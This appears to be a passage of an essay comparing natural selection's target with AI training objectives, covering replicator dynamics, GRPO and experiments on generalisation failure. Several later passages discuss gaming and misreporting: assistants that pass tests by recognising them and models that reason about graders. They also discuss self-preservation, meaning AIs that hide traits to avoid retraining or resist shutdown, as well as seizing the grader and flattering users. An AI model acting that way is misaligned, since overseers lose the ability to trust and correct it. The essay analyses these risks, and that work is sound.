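If the target is share of the gene pool, a shrinking population is not a failure, because alleles for larger families can still gain share. In 2019 Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued that population forecasts should allow for this. Children from large families make up a growing part of each generation and partly inherit the tendency to have many children, so fertility should eventually rise instead of settling at a low level.

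The speed depends on heritability, the fraction of the variation between people that is due to genes they can pass on. A rough rule follows from the equation for Fisher's theorem:

change in average family size per generation = heritability × variance in family size ÷ average family size

If the average is 1.6 children, the variance is also 1.6, and the heritability is 0.1, selection adds 0.1 children per generation. At that rate, going from 1.6 to 2.1 would take five generations, or about 150 years. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the average country has been losing 0.062 births per woman every year, or about 1.9 over a thirty-year generation, which is nearly twenty times the gain from selection. Births cannot keep falling that fast for long from such a low level, so the effect of selection might become visible once other causes stop lowering them.

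The calculation assumes the same genes keep raising fertility as conditions change. An allele that made people careless with condoms might raise fertility in one generation but not in the next, if most couples had switched to contraceptive implants by then. Genes for wanting children would raise fertility more reliably, but they may be rarer or have smaller effects.

Customs can spread faster than genes. A commenter on Cannell's post expected groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, to eventually make up most of the world's population. Another replied that such groups differ mainly in culture, and that the wider society can draw their children away. Either could be right, depending on how many children stay. Suppose couples in a group making up 1 per cent of a population have six children each, all other couples have 1.6, and no one dies in childhood. If all the children stay, the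 group is a majority by the fourth generation. If half of them leave and adopt the majority's habits, the group's share levels off at just under a third. If three quarters leave, the group dwindles.

TekhneMakre accepts that selection might eventually produce people who pursue inclusive fitness more deliberately, and may already be doing so. The present mismatch could therefore be temporary, but it would still have lasted for many generations after people understood what selection favours. The correction would come from some families replacing others rather than from people changing their minds.

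### Humans and the rest of life

If the target is the spread of life as a whole, humans score much worse. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled since before the human-driven extinctions, from 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. People and livestock have multiplied, while wild mammals have declined about sixfold. But the mass of plants has fallen by about half over the course of civilisation, a loss of some 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,500 tonnes for every tonne that mammals have gained. Since plants make up most of the mass of life, that total has roughly halved too.

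*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) confirms the trend among mammals. It estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where much of the research took place, puts today's wild mammals at 60 million tonnes.

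Estimates for earlier periods are much less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the quadrupling depends on one 2008 estimate of how many mammals lived before the extinctions, and that many who repeat the result ignore its uncertainty. If wild herbivores were more abundant than that estimate, humans have added less to the total. The size of the change also depends on the starting date. Our World in Data puts land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, so a comparison that starts at the later date omits the earlier loss of a quarter of the mass.

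*Circling the drain* reports that just under 700 vertebrate species have gone extinct, or survive only in captivity, in the last 520 years of records, and that many smaller animals have surely vanished unnoticed. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of all large land mammal species died out, partly because of humans. But a count of extinctions can leave out most of the damage. Only about 2 per cent of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, while the mass of marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent.

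None of this threatens life itself, because about 90 per cent of bacterial mass lies deep underground or below the sea floor, where human activity hardly reaches. If the target is only the survival of the biosphere, humans have made little difference. They might improve their score by taking life to other planets, as Grace hopes, but they have not done so yet.

### Compared with what?

People who agree on the target and the figures can still reach opposite conclusions because they compare the figures with different things. The table below shows such comparisons for the size of the species and for births per woman.

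| Baseline | 8.3 billion humans | 2.2 births per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Far above, since most species that ever lived are extinct | Far above, since nobody brings up a child by accident |
| Other apes | More than 10,000 times as many as most species | Similar, since females in any steady population average about two surviving young |
| The past | About 2,000 times as many as 11,000 years ago | Less than half the births of the 1950s, but about the long-run number of survivors |
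| What people could achieve | Unknown, and limited by food and space | About a fifth, if ten births are possible |

Most surprisingly, women today have about as many surviving children as the average woman of the past 11,000 years. The population grew from 4 million to 8.3 billion in that time, which is less than 2 per cent per 25-year generation, so the average woman had only about 2.04 children who survived to adulthood. Today's 2.23 births per woman correspond to about 2.03 survivors, and the lower estimate of 2.19 corresponds to 1.99. Modern women score poorly compared with those of the 1950s, when medicine had already saved many children but families were still large in most of the world.

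The baseline of what people could achieve also needs care, because a species can be close to its limit even when nearly every member could leave more descendants. A man who donates sperm might have two hundred children, a hundred times as many as a father of two. But if all men donated sperm, the average man would have no more children than before unless women had more. Women could have more, but not for long. If each had ten children who survived, the population would grow fivefold per generation and pass a trillion in three generations, far more people than the Earth could feed.

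The right baseline depends on the question. Cannell asks whether human intelligence brought the species close to extinction. Comparing with zero suits that question, and the answer so far is no. TekhneMakre asks what people are trying to do, and suggests comparing how much inclusive fitness they get with how much they could get if they pursued it. This comparison tests motives better, because even cattle can do well against the other baselines. Most people score poorly on it, with exceptions such as the most prolific donors.

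Humans have not failed completely on any measure of their own numbers, mass or descendants, but they fall short of what they could achieve on almost every target because few people are trying. For example, people diet, which reduces total human mass, and turn off lights, which reduces energy use. The exception is the target made up of inherited desires, on which people score highly because they act on those desires.

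## What corresponds to each target in AI training

People have to infer natural selection's target from its results, because nobody wrote it down. In AI, engineers write down the training objective, and companies can count how many copies of a model they run. Each proposed target of evolution therefore has a counterpart in AI that someone could measure, at least in principle.

| Target in evolution | Closest counterpart in AI | What success would mean |
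|---|---|---|
| A gene's share of its population | The probability of one way of answering, which each update raises or lowers | That way of answering becomes more common |
| An organism's inclusive fitness | One model's score on its training objective | The model does well on whatever the objective measures |
| Inherited desires | The particular habits that training reinforced | The model keeps those habits in new conditions |
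| The spread of a species | How widely people use a family of models | Many copies run |
| The spread of life | The total amount of AI running | There is a great deal of AI of some kind |

Suppose a coding assistant is rewarded whenever its program passes some automatic tests. It might fix the fault in the program, or it might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Each update makes whichever approach passed more likely, much as selection makes an allele more common. The model's score is the fraction of tests it passes. If customers like the product, the company runs more copies and the model family spreads. An assistant that cheats on every task can still be reinforced, score well and spread.

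Inclusive fitness has a less exact counterpart in AI training than gene shares do. A model in training has no offspring, and usually no relatives to help. The closest thing to kinship is when engineers train several copies of one model on a shared reward. The copies have identical weights, so they are more like the cells of one body than like siblings.

The last two rows have little to do with what anyone wanted from the model. A program that copied itself onto every computer in the world against its makers' wishes would do extremely well on both, and so would a model family that became popular by flattering people.

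Jacob Cannell could object that this mapping is too literal. In Cannell's argument, the number of gene copies matters because it is evolution's standard of success, so its counterpart in AI training should be whatever standard the makers use. Human evolution would then be a case in which a crude process produced plenty of what it selected for. But people have had no way to multiply without multiplying their genes, and nothing similar links an AI system's spread to what its makers want.

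### The replicator equation

The comparison with gene shares is exact in a simple case of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model always chooses from the same list of options. Option i has probability p<sub>i</sub> and earns a fixed reward f<sub>i</sub>. The model stores an adjustable number s<sub>i</sub> for each option and turns these numbers into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> ÷ (the sum of e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> over all options j)

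Adding 1 to an option's number multiplies its odds against each of the others by about 2.7.

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the numbers in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. What counts as fastest depends on how one measures the size of a step. The *natural* version measures it by how much the probabilities change, and in this case it makes each s<sub>i</sub> grow at a rate equal to f<sub>i</sub>. The logarithm of p<sub>i</sub> is s<sub>i</sub> minus the logarithm of the sum in the formula, and the logarithm of that sum grows at a rate equal to the average reward. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

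dp<sub>i</sub>/dt = p<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub> − average f)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for types that reproduce at different rates. An option becomes more common if its reward is above average and rarer if it is below. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) works out the connection for softmax policies, and *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that the update in PPO, a widely used training algorithm, takes the same form when the steps are very small.

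Suppose three options earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and each starts with a probability of one third. At first the middle option's probability stays the same, because its reward equals the average. As the best option becomes more likely, the average rises above 0.5 and the middle option's probability starts to fall. After four units of time the probabilities are 87, 12 and 2 per cent, and the average reward is 0.93.

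The average reward can never fall in this model, because

d(average f)/dt = the variance of f

and a variance cannot be negative. At the start of the example the variance is 0.167, so the average begins to rise at that rate. This is Fisher's theorem again, but here it holds for the total change, because the reward for a correct sum, unlike the fitness of a hawk, stays the same however common it becomes. The guarantee disappears if rewards depend on rivals that are also learning, as they did for AlphaGo.

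Ordinary policy gradient, which measures a step by how much the stored numbers change, does not follow the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate at which each number changes as p<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub> − average f) in its mathematical appendix. The extra factor of p<sub>i</sub> makes rare options slow to spread. If one of two options is better by 1 and starts at a probability of 1 per cent, it reaches 50 per cent after 4.6 units of time under natural policy gradient and 54 under ordinary policy gradient.

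Ties are also handled differently. Under the replicator equation, two equally good options stay in the same ratio, but Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient ascent the one that starts ahead pulls further ahead. Suppose two equally good options start at 30 and 20 per cent, and a worse one starts at 50. By the time the worse option has fallen to 1.3 per cent, the first has about 80 per cent and the second less than 19. So if two motives would lead a model to equally good answers in training, the one that starts out stronger may come to dominate.

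In a real language model, all answers depend on the same weights rather than each having its own adjustable number, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the answers to other questions. The replicator equation describes only what happens to the answers that training scores.

### Scores relative to a group

One popular training method comes even closer to the biologist's idea of relative fitness. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the "workhorse" for improving how language models reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the algorithm computes for each answer

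advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the advantages depend on how many answers in the group are right. If two of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

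In GRPO, a group of two answers with rewards of 3 and 4 gets advantages of −1 and 1, and so does a group with rewards of 0.3 and 0.4. Relative fitness was likewise the same for the growing population and the one heading for extinction. Unlike relative fitness, GRPO also gives −1 and 1 for rewards of 3.9 and 4. It removes the general level of the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the difference between them.

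Even so, an answer like gene A, which spread while making the whole population worse off, cannot arise in the usual set-up. The grader scores each answer separately, so one answer cannot lower the rewards of the others. Engineers can also check whether the average original reward is rising.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO with natural selection and ask what happens when the grader makes mistakes. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, and let J be the share of right answers that the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. They find that

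dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines where training ends up. A grader that passes 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, and wrong answers die out. One that passes 60 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones has a J of −0.1, and wrong answers take over. As long as J stays positive, more errors only slow the learning down.

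Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, with the switch between the two at about zero.

This result depends on the model's assumption that the grader is equally likely to pass every kind of wrong answer. If the grader with a J of 0.7 always passes wrong answers that use one rare trick, the trick earns 1 on average, while an honest right answer earns 0.9. By the replicator equation, the trick then takes over, even though J was well above zero at the start. A grader's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what training will favour, because selection spreads the highest-scoring answers even if they are rare at first.

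This kind of training also needs variants to select from. Rad and colleagues note that if a model never produces a right answer to some question, the probability of that answer stays at zero and no amount of reward can raise it. Mutation gives natural selection new variants, but in this simplified account training can only amplify what was already in the model, most of which came from earlier training on human writing.

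### Frank's account of learning

The biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that natural selection and most learning algorithms share one mathematical form. Starting from the Price equation, he derives

change in parameters = metric × force + bias + noise

In evolution, the parameters are the average values of traits. The force is the slope of fitness, or how much fitness rises with each trait. The metric rescales the force, and in a population it is the table of the traits' variances and covariances. Noise covers chance, and bias covers things such as momentum, which many training algorithms use to keep moving in the direction of recent steps.

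Suppose height and weight each have a variance of 1 in some animal, and their covariance is 0.5 because tall animals tend to be heavy. Fitness rises by 0.1 for each unit of height, and weight doesn't affect it. Selection then raises average height by 0.1 and average weight by 0.05, so a trait can spread through a population just because it is correlated with a useful one. Plain gradient descent uses the simplest metric, which treats every parameter separately, so with the same slopes only height would change. In a neural network, a parameter that does not affect the loss stays where it is, although useless behaviours can still appear because many behaviours share the same parameters.

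Frank also identifies a difference that bears on whether evolution has a target. The Price equation defines fitness as whatever growth took place, so one calculates fitness from the change in frequencies. A learning algorithm starts from a performance function and calculates the change from that. An engineer can therefore find that a training run failed because the model got worse at what the function measures, whereas natural selection cannot fail in this sense.

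Frank stresses that his law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It applies equally to the evolution of foxes and to Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs. We can therefore learn hardly anything about the motives AI training will produce from the fact that it shares this form with evolution. To learn about those motives, we need to know what the parameters are and what they control.

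### What plays the part of the genome?

In the usual comparison, AI training corresponds to natural selection and the trained weights correspond to the genome. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that a genome specifies a brain that learns, along with circuits that reward it for some things and not others, rather than a finished mind. Most of the learning then happens during a person's lifetime. Pope estimates that at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while evolution makes one. When the person dies, what the brain learned is lost, except for what other people have picked up.

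Frank calls this arrangement nonheritable learning, and describes a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan that shows how powerful it can be. Each simulated organism inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one string in about a million brings any benefit. Selection alone can't favour strings that are closer to that one, because a string with 19 correct digits is no better than one with none. Hinton and Nowlan then let each organism try random changes during its life. Organisms that started closer to the beneficial string were more likely to find it, so selection favoured starting closer. Their offspring inherited only the starting string, not the changes made during life.

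Pope argues that foragers and city dwellers are products of two separate training runs. A modern person never lived among foragers, and that person's brain learned from scratch in modern surroundings. Pope therefore rejects the standard story about changed conditions, in which evolution trained humans among foragers and those humans then encountered contraceptives and sucralose. On this view, the difference in behavior between the two groups is unsurprising and tells us little about how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

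Pope's objection also implies that contraception is an example of a badly chosen reward, which can still be dangerous, rather than of inner misalignment. A brain's training signal is roughly pleasure, pain and surprise, none of which refers to inclusive fitness. A couple who use contraception still get much of the reward that their brains learned from.

Pope thinks the same difference explains why human abilities took off suddenly. Once culture let people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers have no similar untapped source of improvement, because they already use most of their computing power for the learning itself. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. He thinks AI abilities might still rise quickly if AI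 systems do AI research, but for reasons unrelated to evolution.

Some defenders of the comparison accept the two levels and move evolution up to the higher one:

| In biology | Evolution as one training run | Evolution as the field of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers trying out designs |
| Genome | Trained weights | Network design, rewards and choice of data |
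| Learning during a lifetime | Learning while in use | Gradient descent |
| Human desires | The model's aims | The model's aims |

The second mapping suggests two gaps to worry about. People do not simply pursue whatever their reward circuits respond to, since many would refuse a drug that gave them constant pleasure. They do not pursue inclusive fitness either. An AI's goals might similarly differ from both the reward it learned from and what the designers of that reward intended. The weakness of this mapping is that engineers are far more capable designers than natural selection. They can rewrite a reward within weeks of seeing it go wrong, while a change in human reward circuits takes many generations to spread.

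A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* would drop the upper level and compare an AI's training only with a person's upbringing. Brains and language models both start out partly random and learn by prediction and reward, and both learn from a lot of language. The commenter thinks this comparison leads to different conclusions from the evolutionary one, but would still rather rely on experiments with language models. That preference seems right. Upbringing works more like AI training than evolution does, but parents cannot read or edit a child's brain, and nobody knows exactly what reward a child is learning from.

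The philosopher Will MacAskill raised related objections to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts evolution as a way to show general readers that a system may not pursue what it was trained for, but thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He argues that developers are trying to make models that will pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar conditions, whereas evolution had no such aim for inclusive fitness. Developers can observe a model in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can shape one mind in detail instead of selecting among random genomes, and can look inside it to some extent. They can also train against a desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection strongly favoured.

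A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had mistaken which claim the comparison was meant to support. On this reading, the book uses evolution only to show that the path from training to preferences is complicated, even within one training run. Its much stronger conclusion needs further premises, such as that developers will struggle to notice and fix the complications. Some complications might appear only after an AI has reflected on its own aims or built other AIs. Critics of this reply said that few readers would take the argument so narrowly, and that the book's authors should have explained how a claim about one run applies to developers who inspect the results and try again.

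The two sides are using different columns of the table. If evolution stands for a single run of gradient descent, MacAskill's list doesn't undermine the comparison, because testing and inspection happen outside that run. But the list does describe what evolution lacked if evolution stands for the whole of AI development. Either way, the danger depends on how well the tests and repairs work, and human evolution is no evidence about that because nobody was testing or repairing.

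Developers may never be able to test how an AI would behave if it acquired great power. When technology gave people many more options, they found new ways to satisfy old desires, and great power would also give an AI many more options. Developers can give a model a little power and observe it, but that may be too little to reveal anything. They can also try to convince a model that it has a lot of power, but a capable model may not believe them.

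### Experiments with a known objective

Researchers who train a model know exactly what they rewarded. Barzdukas and colleagues used this to show how little success in training can determine a model's behaviour elsewhere. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After this stage, the model imitated each character about half the time.

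The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers only on questions labelled A. It learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original model's 65 per cent, and accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost any knowledge. When the researchers rewarded correct answers on B instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob, and accuracy on A fell sharply.

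This is selection between two types. Alice earned more than the average and Bob earned nothing, so Alice's share rose to 100 per cent. Training rewarded correct answers and never refusals, but refusing B also spread because it was one of Alice's traits. Larger models from three families gave the same result. The result was nearly as clear in a variation where the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese.

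A version with twenty characters and six labels worked the same way. Each character answered on a different set of three labels. The researchers rewarded correct answers on A, D and F, and the one character that answered on all three took over, even though nine others answered on two of them. Accuracy reached about 60 per cent on A, D and F and fell to zero on the other three labels.

Another version tested repeated retraining on recent tasks as a remedy. The labels were years, and each of three characters answered questions up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused any from later years. After training on questions from 2025, the 2025 character accounted for 81 per cent of answers. After further training on questions from 2026, the 2026 character accounted for 96 per cent. Each round fixed the latest failure, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

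Human evolution happened once, so nobody can rerun it with a different criterion and see which motives change. Barzdukas and colleagues could start from the same model, reward A or B, and repeat each experiment with five random seeds. They also knew that the model could answer the questions it refused. With humans, it is much harder to tell whether selection failed to instil a motive or whether no genome could have instilled it.

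But the researchers put Alice and Bob into the model themselves, as they acknowledge. The experiments show that training can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but not how often ordinary training leaves a model with such policies to select from. They also test a small model's behavior, not its goals. They are useful as a lesson about inference, since a perfect record on A can't distinguish Alice from a model that answers everything.

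This is more worrying if models can tell training from real use. Barzdukas and colleagues say extensive evidence already shows that leading models can recognise artificial tests. They also cite a March 2026 report by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on models that reason about whether they are in training and what a likely grader would reward.

Such reasoning does not necessarily show that the models want reward for its own sake, as the counterpart of a human who pursues inclusive fitness would. A student who asks what will be in the exam may care only about the mark, or may need the mark to become a doctor. Similarly, a model might think about its grader because it wants a high score, because the grading rules help it to understand the task, or because it has some other aim and expects a low score to lead to retraining. These motives would lead to different behaviour when a high score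 no longer serves the other purposes, and researchers can set up that situation on purpose.

A model that pursued reward above all else could still be dangerous, because taking control of the grader might be the surest way to get a high score.

### Selection among AI systems

Natural selection might also act on AI systems after training, as they compete for users and computing power. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, companies keep some and drop others, and new versions inherit much from old ones. He expects competition to push companies and governments towards the most effective systems, and expects those systems to be deceptive and seek power.

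Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but think this proves little, because dogs meet them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for gentleness, and people may kill a dog that bites. They argue that the important question is who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members breed, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and outcompeting its rivals.

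Boudry and Friederich add that AI development differs from ordinary evolution in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so a new model may have many unrelated "parents". Engineers also make large changes on purpose, whereas genes mostly change by small accidents. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats such features as matters of degree, so a process can be more or less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich place AI development towards the less Darwinian end.

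A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for killing efficiently, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Customers can also select for traits that a company did not intend. Suppose two versions of an assistant start with equal numbers of users, and one keeps 95 per cent of them each month while the other keeps 90 per cent. If neither gains new users, the first will have about 66 per cent of the remaining users after a year. If users stay with it because it flatters them, flattery will have become more common even though no one chose it.

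Boudry and Friederich answer worries about market competition by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer under competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and can fail in many ways, and that its developers do not fully understand how it works. To the last point, they reply that breeders got the animals they wanted without knowing anything about DNA.

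That comparison works for traits that breeders can see. A dog cannot work out that its breeder is checking for aggression and behave gently until it has had puppies. An AI that understands how its developers choose between models might hide a trait in a similar way. Boudry and Friederich object that this possibility presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, since only a system that already cared about its own survival would hide. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who argues that selection would produce the selfishness. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because a system could want to avoid retraining for the sake of almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside as separate, and they do not claim to have ruled out a catastrophe with another cause.

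They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems did go feral. Systems that copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing power would face the same kind of selection as wild animals, and those that resisted being switched off would tend to last. This is the only case in which the spread of a model family, or of AI as a whole, would become a criterion that shapes AI systems.

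Boudry and Friederich doubt that such a period would last, because very intelligent systems would probably plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. Goals would then guide selection, as they do when humans breed animals or plants, but people would have lost control of the process and the systems would choose the criteria they preferred.
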